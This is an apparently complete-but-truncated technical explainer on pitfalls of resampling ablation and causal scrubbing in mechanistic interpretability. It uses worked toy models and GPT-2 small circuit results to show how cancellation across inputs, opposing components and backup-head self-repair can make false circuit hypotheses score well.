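# Cancellation, self-repair and compensating paths as pitfalls of resampling tests

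## How resampling tests a claim about a model's parts

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. A typical finding names a few parts and the job each one does. For example, one part might detect which name in a sentence occurs twice, and another might copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers can test such a finding with resampling ablation. They replace the activations of all the other parts (the numbers a part puts out on a given input) with the activations those parts had on a different input, then check whether the behaviour persists. This gives researchers a number instead of only their own judgement, but the number can mislead because errors on different inputs can average out, parts can have opposing effects, and later parts can compensate for what was replaced.

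### Components, the residual stream and circuits

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which consists of one or more attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to the present one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, write this for token *i* at layer *ℓ* as

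$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* is the attention output and *m* the MLP output. The running total *x* is the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the total into one score per vocabulary token, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split the final score into one contribution per component. But later components also read that sum, so changing an early head changes the input to every component downstream of it, which causes most of the problems with resampling tests.

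Researchers often measure behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit, or score, of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 2 means the model assigns "Mary" about 7.4 times the probability of "John".

A circuit hypothesis is a claim that certain components, with certain connections between them, produce a behaviour on a given set of inputs, and that nothing else matters for it. Some hypotheses also state what each component represents. The best-known example is the circuit that researchers proposed to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John.

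### What to put in a component's place

Testing whether a component matters requires replacing its output, and the choice of replacement affects the result more than one might expect. Following *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), we can write a head's output on input *x* as $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average over a reference set of inputs and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the input.

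| Ablation | What later components receive |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | $\mu$ |
| Resampling | $\mu + \delta(x')$, for another input *x′* |

Zero ablation has the weakest justification. Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, since nothing in training makes it neutral. Because all components read from the shared stream, zeroing an irrelevant one can also give relevant ones inputs unlike any they received in training. As expected, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that the extracted submodel needed more components to maintain its performance under zero ablation.

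In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, made the case for resampling over both alternatives in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They argue that when a researcher says a component doesn't matter, the intended claim is that the behaviour may depend on the component having its usual range of outputs, but not on which output goes with which input. Resampling tests this claim because it keeps the component's usual distribution of activations and removes only the link to the present input. A stronger claim, that the network never uses the activations at all, would imply that replacing them with enormous numbers does no harm, but in practice this wrecks the model.

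An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* lists problems with replacing a module's activation with its mean instead of a resampled value. The mean may not resemble any real activation. If the activations lie on a ring, for example, the mean falls in the empty middle. An unusual value can also shift the output in an arbitrary direction. Suppose a regression model gives larger answers when an unimportant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation then increases the error on data where the model already guesses too high, which makes the module look useful, and reduces the error where the model guesses too low, which makes the module look harmful.

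The remaining example in the appendix is a model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. The model normally relies on M1 and M2, and falls back on M3 when dropout silences M2. If M2 is zeroed out, M3 takes over, so M2 appears to do nothing. If M2 is instead given its activation from a different input, M3 stays inactive, the model uses the wrong information from M2, and performance falls. The example is somewhat unrealistic, according to the appendix, but it clearly shows how a backup can hide a part's importance. Resampling reveals that importance here, though it does not always do so.

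*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampling ablation both remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt has the same grammatical form, resampling doesn't disrupt the components that handle grammar, and a circuit can pass the test without containing them. Studies also differ in how they choose *x′*. Chan and colleagues draw it at random from the dataset, while many circuit studies pair each prompt with one specific altered version.

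The choice of ablation can even create findings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits extracted from one band of inputs work better on that band. With resampling they did, by a small but statistically significant margin in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it vanished, even changing sign in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. *Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation as a plain test of what happens when a head is gone, partly because the mean ablations it tried barely separated one group of heads from another. So resampling is arguably the best test of the claim "this information doesn't matter", but other questions may call for a different ablation.

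### Causal scrubbing on a small example

Replacing one component at a time tests one small claim at a time. Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis by simultaneously making every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the published version of the same work, requires the researcher to supply three things:

- the model graph *G*, a diagram of the network's actual computation, which must give the same output as the network on every input in the dataset;
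- the interpretation graph *I*, a diagram of the simpler computation the researcher believes is going on;
- the correspondence *c*, which maps each node of *I* to a node of *G* and respects the connections between them.

Any node of *G* that the correspondence leaves out is, by the researcher's own claim, unimportant.

In the worked example, each input is three numbers, $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$, with a true-or-false label. In the model graph, nodes A, B and C read the input, node D reads A, B and C, and the loss compares D with the label. In the interpretation graph, A stands for "$z_1$ is greater than 3", B for "$z_2$ is greater than 3", and D for "at least one of these holds". C and $z_3$ have no role in the interpretation.

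Two kinds of replacement should then be harmless. First, the researcher may replace an important node's activation with its activation on any input where the interpretation gives the same value. For example, $z_1$ exceeds 3 on both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. B's activations are not interchangeable here, because $z_2$ exceeds 3 only on the first input. Second, where the interpretation assigns no role, as with C, or with $z_2$ and $z_3$ where they feed into A, the researcher may use a value from any input.

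The algorithm applies these permissions recursively, from the output back to the input. One pass could go like this (the inputs after the first two are made up for illustration):

1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7), with the label True. The interpretation gives D the value True here.
2. Draw an input at random from those where D is also True, say (8, 0, 4). D now has to be rebuilt to match this input.
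3. On (8, 0, 4) the interpretation makes A true and B false. For A, draw any input with $z_1$ above 3, say (9, 2, 2). For B, draw any with $z_2$ at most 3, say (1, 3, 6). For C, take the activation on a completely random input.
4. Feed A the number 9 as $z_1$, with $z_2$ and $z_3$ from a fresh random input. Feed B the number 3 as $z_2$, with $z_1$ and $z_3$ from another random input.
5. Run A, B and D forward on these values and compute the loss against the original label, True.

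D's final value is computed from parts of five inputs, none of which was chosen for being the reference. If the hypothesis is right, D should still be True. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such passes, and it should match the model's ordinary loss if the hypothesis is right.

Step 3 draws the inputs for A and B separately but matches both to the same input, (8, 0, 4), so each combination of true and false at A and B occurs as often as it does in the data. The appendix proves more generally that each node of the interpretation receives the same joint distribution of interpreted inputs as in an ordinary run, and that the inputs are otherwise as random as possible (the distribution has maximum entropy).

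Step 4 also requires all the unimportant parents of one node to take their values from the *same* random input, which is why A's $z_2$ and $z_3$ come as a pair. Without this rule, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. For example, an attention layer drawn as one node would take a single random input, while the same layer drawn head by head would take a dozen. Different nodes still get different random inputs, so what goes into A is independent of what goes into B. According to the appendix, other conventions are also reasonable, but they test slightly different hypotheses. Drawing more inputs independently allows more swaps, which makes the claim more specific and the test harder to pass.

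There is decent evidence that causal scrubbing can tell better hypotheses from worse ones when effects such as cancellation don't interfere. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* built a graph that adds four random digits in a fixed order and scrubbed it under 24 hypotheses, one for each possible ordering of the digits. The correct hypothesis had a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Hypotheses that only swapped the two digits in the first addition did equally well, as they should, because the order of those two digits doesn't affect the computation. The more of the computation a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its error.

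Brinkmann and colleagues applied the method to a trained six-layer transformer that finds paths through a tree. They hypothesised that the output of the attention head in layer *ℓ* encodes the node *ℓ* − 1 steps above the goal. If so, the output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. They swapped the outputs and recovered close to 100% of the performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, the swap still worked for the first four layers, but in the last two it led the model to confident wrong answers. This result is useful because it shows where the explanation stops holding.

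### Loss recovered

A scrubbed loss of 0.3 means little by itself, so Chan and colleagues put it on a scale:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's own loss and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss after the researcher shuffles the labels, so that its predictions are unrelated to them. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the original. The score can go above 100% or below zero and, according to the appendix, should not be read as a true fraction.

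The warning matters because the shuffled baseline is easy to beat. Its confident wrong guesses give it a higher loss than a model that knows nothing about the question and gives every answer equal probability. Suppose a model always gives 99% to the right answer on evenly split yes-or-no questions. Its loss is about 0.01, or about 2.31 with shuffled labels. Giving each answer 50% yields a loss of 0.69, which counts as 70% of the loss recovered. Brinkmann and colleagues instead use this equal-probability model as their baseline, so it scores zero on their scale. A scrubbed loss of 0.3 would be 87% on the first scale and 58% on the second. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking their baselines.

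### Keeping the parts or replacing them

Resampling can test whether the hypothesised parts of a model are sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. In a sufficiency test, the researcher resamples everything except those parts. If the behaviour survives, the hypothesised parts were enough to produce it. Causal scrubbing is mainly a sufficiency test, but it is stricter because it also resamples the important parts while preserving what they supposedly represent. In a necessity test, the researcher resamples only the hypothesised parts, and if the behaviour collapses, it depended on them.

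The two can disagree. With two heads that each do the whole job, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary.

### Direct and total effect

A necessity test measures different things depending on whether later components can change in response. This distinction comes from causal mediation analysis, the study of how a cause works through intermediate steps. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) proposes causal mediation analysis as a common foundation for interpretability.

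Write *w* for the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit difference, that is, the unembedding vector of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. A component that adds the vector $c_k$ to the stream contributes $w \cdot c_k$. (Strictly, the model rescales the stream just before the output, and researchers hold that scale fixed to make the sum work.) Now replace $c_k$ with $\tilde{c}_k$. The direct effect counts only the component's own write to the output, with later components fixed:

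$$\text{direct effect} = w \cdot (\tilde{c}_k - c_k)$$

The total effect lets every later component recompute its output from the altered stream:

$$\text{total effect} = w \cdot (\tilde{c}_k - c_k) + \sum_{j \text{ later}} w \cdot (\tilde{c}_j - c_j)$$

Suppose a head contributes 3 to the logit difference and its replacement contributes 0, while a later head's contribution rises from 0.5 to 2.5 in response. The direct effect is −3 and the total effect is −1. Both measurements are correct, but only the total effect includes the later head's response.

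Total effect alone can make important heads in a real model seem almost dispensable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied the task of choosing between Mary and John when the main heads that copy the name fail. Backup heads compensated for much of the loss, and the logit difference fell only from 2.574 to 2.290, about 11%.

### Two wrong verdicts

A resampling test can pass a false hypothesis. A true hypothesis implies that the permitted replacements leave the average loss unchanged, but a false one may imply the same thing, and the loss may in fact stay unchanged. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* makes this point by treating the method as a way to compute a prediction from a hypothesis, since a false hypothesis can yield a true prediction. This usually happens through cancellation, where the replacements do real damage but an effect of the opposite sign offsets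 it before it reaches the average.

Self-repair can also make a true hypothesis look incomplete. Suppose a researcher correctly identifies the heads that produce an answer in the undisturbed run, resamples them, and finds the answer largely intact because other heads compensate. Those other heads may have contributed almost nothing before the intervention, but the researcher could easily conclude that the circuit has missing members or that the original heads never mattered much.

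## Errors on different inputs that average out

A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing when the replacements raise the loss on some inputs and lower it equally on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) demonstrates this with two synthetic models simple enough to work through by hand. In both, a hypothesis that is wrong about what the model computes gets a perfect score.

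### Two false hypotheses with perfect scores

The first model receives two bits, with all four combinations equally common. The right answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong whenever the second bit is 1, and its mean absolute error is 0.5.

Under the false hypothesis, only the second bit matters, so the researcher can swap in any input with the same second bit. This makes the first bit random, and since the model returns the first bit, its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On 00 and 10, where the model was right, the expected error rises from 0 to 0.5. On 01 and 11, where it was wrong, the expected error falls from 1 to 0.5. The average error is still 0.5.

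The test is almost too easy to fool in this example because the model does no better than chance. Shuffling the labels also gives a loss of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered becomes zero divided by zero. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100% because the scrubbed loss equals the original. Even the hypothesis that neither bit matters would pass.

The second model does much better than chance. Its input is a list of digits from 0 to 9 and then a last term, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The right answer is the sum of all the terms. The model computes this sum and then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last term.

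Under this hypothesis, the researcher may replace the last term $z$ with the last term $z'$ of a random input. The scrubbed error is then $|2 + z' - z|$. There are three possible results:

- With probability 1/4, a −1 replaces a +1. The output drops by 2, which exactly corrects the model's mistake, and the error is 0.
- With probability 1/2, the two terms are the same and the error stays at 2.
- With probability 1/4, a +1 replaces a −1. The output rises by 2 and the error becomes 4.

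The mean is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 = 2$$

which is the model's original loss. Shuffled labels give a loss of 6.0, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 100% of the loss, even though the model plainly uses the last term.

### Why a high loss leaves more room

Absolute error can't fall below zero, so a replacement can't reduce an input's error by more than its current value. If a model is perfect, no error can fall, so any damage raises the average. If the model's average error is *L*, improvements on some inputs can offset at most *L* of average damage.

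Changing the offset in the sum example shows this. If the model adds *b* instead of 2, with *b* between 0 and 2, the three scrubbed errors are 2 − *b*, *b* and 2 + *b*, and the mean error is 1 + *b*/2. For a perfect model (*b* = 0), the loss rises from 0 to 1 and the test rejects the false hypothesis. At *b* = 1, the loss rises from 1 to 1.5, and at *b* = 2 it stays at 2.

Whether the effects cancel also depends on the choice of loss. In the sum example, they no longer cancel under squared error, where the original loss is 4 and the scrubbed loss is 6. A researcher could still miss this difference on the usual percentage scale. For lists with three digits before the last term, shuffled labels give a squared error of 55.5, so the false hypothesis recovers about 96% of the loss.

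Scrubbing can also raise a model's score when the model declines to answer some inputs. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which the model must guess the last bit of a hash (a scrambled version of a number), with small stakes in easy mode and large ones in hard mode. The model can't compute hashes, so it guesses in easy mode and says "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average score of 0.25. Under the false hypothesis, it outputs the correct answer in hard mode. To scrub a hard input, the researcher therefore replaces it with another input that has the same hypothesised output. Half the time this is an easy input on which the model's guess happens to match the correct bit for the hard one. The expected score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in easy mode but rises from 0 to 5 in hard mode. The average is now 2.625, more than ten times the original, because the correct answers were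 used to choose the replacement inputs.

Scheurer and colleagues do not say how often such situations occur in trained networks. Some evidence now comes from the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to choose between names such as Mary and John. Researchers often score this task by the average logit difference, which has no upper or lower limit, so errors on different inputs can cancel even when the model is very accurate.

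Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared several proposed circuits with the full model prompt by prompt. Under resampling, the circuits found by Edge Pruning, an automated method that learns which connections to keep, scored 1.002 on average logit difference, where 1 is a perfect match with the model. But they agreed with the model on only 93.7% of the prompts it got right and 17.6% of those it got wrong. The logit difference must have fallen on the 6% or so of right answers that the circuits flipped, so it must have risen on other prompts to keep the average level. Errors therefore cancelled across inputs in a trained network, though one task can't establish how common this is.

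The circuit researchers found by hand shows a similar pattern under mean ablation. It scored 0.956 and matched 99.5% of the model's right answers, but only 15.2% of its errors. At those rates, it would lose about 500 right answers in 100,000 prompts and gain about 750. Accuracy would move from 99.1% to 99.4%, a change unlikely to raise concern.

### Comparing input by input

The obvious remedy is to compare the scrubbed model with the original before averaging. There are several ways to do this, all of which catch the false hypothesis in the sum example.

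Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. Averaged over many replacements, the error falls from 2 to 1 for lists that end in +1 and rises from 2 to 3 for lists that end in −1. The two groups differ only in the term that the hypothesis ignores, so comparing them also shows the researcher where to look.

For a single number, a researcher can average the absolute change in loss:

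$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{model}}\big| \quad \text{instead of} \quad \big|\,\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{scrubbed}}] - \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{model}}]\,\big|$$

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure of this kind, called the average unexplained effect. In the sum example, the error changes by 2 half the time, so the measure is 1 instead of 0. The paper also divides this measure by the effect of replacing the entire input, which is about 4.4 here (again with three digits before the last term). On that scale, the false hypothesis explains about 77% of the behaviour instead of 100%.

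The third option ignores the labels and compares the two outputs directly. In the sum example, the outputs differ by 2 half the time, so the average distance is 1. For a language model, the usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because it is never negative, its average can only be zero if it is zero on every input, so opposite errors can't offset each other. Scheurer and colleagues initially suspected that cancellation could still occur, since the KL divergence is also averaged over inputs.

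Comparing outputs also catches changes that the loss misses. If a replacement turned an overestimate of 2 into an underestimate of 2, the output would move by 4 but the absolute error would stay the same. A reader of the *Causal scrubbing* appendix gave a more extreme case, in which a model computes the sine of its input but all the labels are zero. A hypothesis that turned the output into a cosine would leave the average squared error unchanged.

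Averaging is still unsafe for rare inputs. Edge Pruning trains its circuits to minimise KL divergence from the full model, yet the circuits reproduce few of the model's errors. The model is wrong on less than 1% of the prompts, so those prompts carry little weight in the average. Zhang and colleagues gave them half the total weight in another automated method, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time. Agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on its errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on its right answers. They recommend reporting the two figures separately.

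A stricter alternative is to report the error on the worst input. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on a million pairs of inputs and replacements. For two of the three circuits tested, the worst cases lay more than five standard deviations from the mean. Improvements on other inputs can't offset the damage when only the maximum is reported, but the maximum is a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is overall.

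### Whether a hypothesis should explain noise

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, objected to these remedies in the discussion of Scheurer and colleagues' work. Researchers sometimes want to explain an average, such as why a model does well on a validation set. A model may also contain interference that acts like random noise. An explanation that omits the noise will score badly on KL divergence, even if the noise has nothing to do with why the model works. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix adds that matching the full range of outputs would require explaining even a randomly initialised model, which isn't doing anything interesting.

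The appendix gives the example of a neuron that stores two unrelated quantities at once, so that each slightly corrupts the model's reading of the other. The proposed hypothesis explains how the model reads each quantity and treats the corruption as an unexplained error term. Scrubbing moves the corruption to different inputs, where it does roughly the same harm on average. The appendix counts this as success, although any input-by-input comparison would count it as failure.

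The sum example can show how hard it is to satisfy both sides. Suppose a second model sums every term, adds 2, and then adds a wobble of +1 or −1 that depends on an irrelevant property of the list. A researcher correctly describes the sum and the added 2 but leaves the wobble unexplained. The results on the right come from resampling the wobble, and those on the left are for the false hypothesis about the original model.

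| Measure | False: last term ignored | True, but wobble unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Expected error on one input | 2 → 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 → 2 |
| Average absolute change in error | 1 | 1 |
| Average distance between outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 4 → 6 | 5 → 5 |

Both hypotheses pass on average absolute error, while the measures that compare input by input penalise both equally. Only squared error distinguishes them, because the last term is part of the right answer and the wobble isn't. This partly supports Shlegeris, since a well-chosen average can detect the mistake without being affected by noise. But it isn't a general solution, because every error in the XOR example is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing.

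The reply to Shlegeris was that apparent noise on one dataset may matter on another. A leftover memorised rule might do no net harm on the test data but ruin performance elsewhere. If a replacement that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis changes the output, the hypothesis is missing something. The sum example supports this side as well. If new data has a last term of +5 or −5, the model's error is still 2, but the scrubbed errors are now 8, 2 and 12, with a mean of 6. The hypothesis therefore makes a badly wrong prediction on the new data, even though it looked perfect on the old data.

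The disagreement is largely about whether the unexplained part of a model's behaviour is random. In GPT-2 small's errors on the indirect-object task, much of it apparently isn't random and has causes that the handmade circuit left out. Zhang and colleagues added 63 omitted combinations of attention head and token position back to the circuit. On fresh prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Many of the recovered errors also depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word with information from "snack", the right name came back in 107 of 137 cases. It is not yet known whether the same holds for other tasks.

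Researchers can also overreact to differences between inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extremely bad scores on individual inputs are mostly an artefact of how the score is defined. They study a common measure that divides the circuit's effect by the model's own effect. A gap of 0.04 between the two effects is a 200% error if the model's effect is 0.02, but a 5% error if it is 0.80. Loss recovered is also a ratio, so computing it separately for each input can cause the same problem, and reporting plain differences is probably better.

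Researchers sometimes want effects to cancel across inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model asked which of two animals is bigger. Its answer depends partly on facts about the animals and partly on how common their names are. If the dataset also contains every question with "smaller" in place of "bigger", the effect of name frequency helps on one version and hurts on the other. Comparing average losses removes this effect and leaves the part that concerns facts about animals. They warn that the same comparison can make a bad hypothesis look good, so it only makes sense when the researcher has planned the cancellation and knows what it removes.

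### What no comparison of outputs can detect

All these measures depend only on the model's output and the label, so they miss any replacement that leaves the output unchanged. Suppose one component of the sum model adds three times the first digit and another subtracts the same amount. Under a false hypothesis that mentions neither component, the researcher can resample both. If both take their values from the same random input, as causal scrubbing requires for unimportant parents of the same node, they still add up to zero. The output is then the same on every input, so the loss, the distance between outputs and the worst case all fail to reveal the error. When the reader with the sine example proposed comparing outputs, one of the method's developers replied with a model that adds two copies of the sine and subtracts a third. A circuit with a single copy gives the same output as this model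 on every input.

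## Components that cancel within a single run

A three-component model is enough to show how components that cancel on the same input can make a resampling test misleading, and why the result depends on where the replacement activations come from.

### A score that rises and falls

The right answer, *s*, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Three components write

$$A = 3s, \qquad B = 2s, \qquad N = -2s$$

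and the model adds them up, answering +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Multiplying the total by *s* gives the margin for the right answer, which is 3 on every input. If we treat the margin *m* as a logit difference, the log loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, or 0.049 at a margin of 3.

When a component that the hypothesis leaves out is resampled, it takes its sign from another input's answer. That sign is right only half the time, so the component contributes zero to the margin on average. The mean margin is therefore the sum of the kept components' contributions.

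| Hypothesis | Mean margin | Share of the model's margin |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 3 | 100% |
| {A, B} | 5 | 167% |
| {A, N} | 1 | 33% |
| {A, B, N} | 3 | 100% |

Only the last hypothesis is complete, but {A} also scores 100% with just one of the three components. Adding B to {A} raises the score to 167%, while adding N instead lowers it to 33%. In either case, adding the remaining component brings the score back to 100%. A researcher who adds only B or only N to {A} could easily conclude that the addition was a mistake, even though the model uses both components.

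Adding a missing component can't move a circuit further from the full model when there are only two components to find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the ways components combine as logic gates. In its two-input ADDER gate, the effect is largest when both inputs are present, so adding a missing input always brings the circuit closer to the full model. When there are three inputs of mixed sign, adding one can leave another missing, which may move the circuit further from the model.

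Penalising scores above 100% doesn't help much. In the ratio that Wu and colleagues study, an effect is the change in score when the original input replaces an altered one. Suppose the altered input has the opposite answer. The full model's margin then goes from −3 to 3, a change of 6. The margin of {A, B} goes from −3 to 7, which gives a ratio of 10/6, and that of {A, N} goes from −3 to −1, which gives 2/6. These ratios match the percentages in the table. Their final measure is the ratio's distance from 1, which is 0.67 for {A, B} and {A, N} but zero for {A}, so {A}, the least complete of the four hypotheses, ties for first place with the complete one.

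Automated searches can stop too early for the same reason. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which studies how language models do arithmetic but fail to check it, ranks the connections in a model by the absolute size of their estimated effects. The search starts with the top 100, adds 20 at a time and stops at the first circuit that recovers between 99% and 101% of the logit difference. A similar search on the three-component model would stop at {A} if it started with one component. If it started with two, they would recover 167% or 33% of the logit difference, so the search would continue and return all three. The circuits in the paper may be complete, but meeting the stopping rule doesn't prove that they are.

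### Shared and independent replacements

The mean margin is the same whether or not B and N take their new values from the same input, because it is a plain sum and each component's average contribution doesn't depend on what the other components do. This choice does affect other measures.

Suppose the researcher tests {A} and takes B and N from one random input with answer *s′*. B and N contribute 2*s′* and −2*s′*, so the total is still 3*s* on every draw and comparing outputs cannot detect the omission.

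Now suppose the researcher draws a separate input for each. Half the time the two inputs have the same answer, B and N still cancel, and the margin is 3. A quarter of the time both contributions happen to favour the right answer and the margin is 7. In the remaining quarter both favour the wrong answer and the margin is −1. The expected log loss is

$$\tfrac12 \ln(1+e^{-3}) + \tfrac14 \ln(1+e^{-7}) + \tfrac14 \ln(1+e^{1}) \approx 0.353$$

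Shuffled labels give a loss of 1.549, so {A} recovers (1.549 − 0.353)/(1.549 − 0.049), or about 80%.

| Measure for {A} | One shared input | Independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | always 3 | 3, 7 or −1 |
| Mean margin | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Log loss | 0.049 | 0.353 |
| Loss recovered | 100% | 80% |
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 0.30 |

The loss rises because the model's prediction was already nearly certain. Increasing the margin from 3 to 7 lowers the loss by only 0.048, while decreasing it from 3 to −1 raises the loss by 1.265. But the mean margin does not show the problem under either scheme.

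It isn't obvious how a researcher would react to a score of 80%. In the discussion of *Causal scrubbing*, one of its developers later admitted that they didn't know what such scores mean, though a score like 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. By that standard, a researcher would re-examine an explanation that scored 80% but not one that scored 100%. Here the two scores differ only because of how the researcher drew the replacements.

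Independent draws work well in this example because B and N are large relative to A. If A wrote 10*s*, the three possible margins would be 10, 14 and 6. Accuracy would stay at 100%, and {A} would recover about 99.99% of the loss even though it omits two components.

Shared draws can also hide partial cancellation. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* guessed that comparing losses input by input would still miss causes that exactly oppose each other, but that this would be rarer in practice. Exact opposition is probably rare, but suppose N writes −1.5*s*, so that it cancels only three quarters of B. The model's margin is now 3.5, and {A} gives 3.5 or 2.5 with a shared input. {A} keeps 86% of the mean margin and recovers almost 99% of the loss, which many researchers would be happy with.

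### How the graph decides which draw is used

By default, causal scrubbing uses the shared draw for B and N because they are unimportant parents of the same node. The false hypothesis therefore gets a perfect score.

A researcher who wants independent draws has to specify them, for example by adding two nodes to the interpretation, one for B and one for N, and giving each a value that is the same for every input. The interpretation still attaches no information to either component, so any input is an acceptable replacement. But the algorithm now treats B and N as separate nodes and draws an input for each.

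Giving every unimportant part its own input would again make the result depend on how finely the researcher draws the graph. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives another reason against it. The developers want the scrubbed model's inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable" and keep some of the correlations found in training, though they aren't sure which correlations matter. If every part took its own input, a researcher would immediately have to add claims about which parts belong together to avoid a very high loss.

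One can also argue that the shared test gives the right answer to a narrower claim. B and N together contribute nothing on this dataset, so their sum doesn't matter, but it's false that neither component matters. This difference affects predictions about edits to the model. Under {A}, resampling N alone should leave the mean margin at 3, but the margin rises to 5.

The sine model that Lawrence Chan, one of the method's developers, offered in reply to the proposal to compare outputs has a similar structure:

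$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$$

Chan still expected fewer false hypotheses to pass when researchers compare outputs. The example also shows that the winning circuit needn't be unique, since either of the two positive sines will do and the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

The choice of draw matters even more here than in the three-component model. Let *x* be uniform over a full cycle, let the labels be sin(*x*), and measure squared error. If the omitted sine and the negative sine share an input, they cancel, the error stays at 0 and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. If they take independent inputs, the scrubbed error is the average of $(\sin x' - \sin x'')^2$, which is 1. Shuffling the labels also gives an error of 1, so the same hypothesis recovers 0% of the loss.

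### Omitted inhibitory circuits

A trained model might contain something like N to suppress a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply. *Causal scrubbing* lists this among the method's limitations and gives the negative heads in GPT-2 small as an example. On inputs where the rule does apply, the parts that suppress it only hurt performance. A hypothesis that leaves them out overstates the rule's contribution, and this surplus can make up for other parts that the hypothesis has missed.

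The three-component model shows both effects if we take B as the rule and N as the part that inhibits it. Together B and N contribute nothing, yet a hypothesis that includes only B keeps 67% of the margin. When a researcher goes from the complete hypothesis to {A}, leaving out N adds 2 to the mean margin and leaving out B subtracts 2, so the mean margin reveals neither omission.

N has no purpose on this dataset alone. But suppose the model also receives inputs on which the rule is wrong, so that B writes −2*s* and N, which always opposes B, writes +2*s*. With N, the margin is 3 on both kinds of input. Without it, the margin is 5 where the rule works and 1 where it fails. If the two kinds are equally common, removing N raises the average log loss from 0.049 to 0.160. Removing B as well would avoid this increase, but training doesn't necessarily find the simplest solution. A researcher who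 tests only inputs where the rule works will not see N's benefit.

A broader dataset can expose some of these omissions. On the narrow dataset, {A, B} recovers about 102% of the loss, because the only resampled component was doing harm. On the mixed dataset, its margins are 3, 7 and −1, in the same proportions as before, and it recovers only 80%. But {A} still passes on the mixed dataset if B and N share an input, because N opposes B on every input of either kind.

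The developers don't think this fault is specific to causal scrubbing. They see an interpretability hypothesis as an argument that later arguments can overturn, unlike a mathematical proof, and they think the hypotheses that wrongly pass are ones that omit a correlation. For {A}, the omitted correlation is that B and N always have opposite signs. Pointing this out overturns the claim that neither matters, even if the original score was 100%.

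### When independent draws flatter a hypothesis

After the example of {A}, it might seem safest to draw everything independently. That can go wrong in the other direction. For any two terms *X* and *Y*,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

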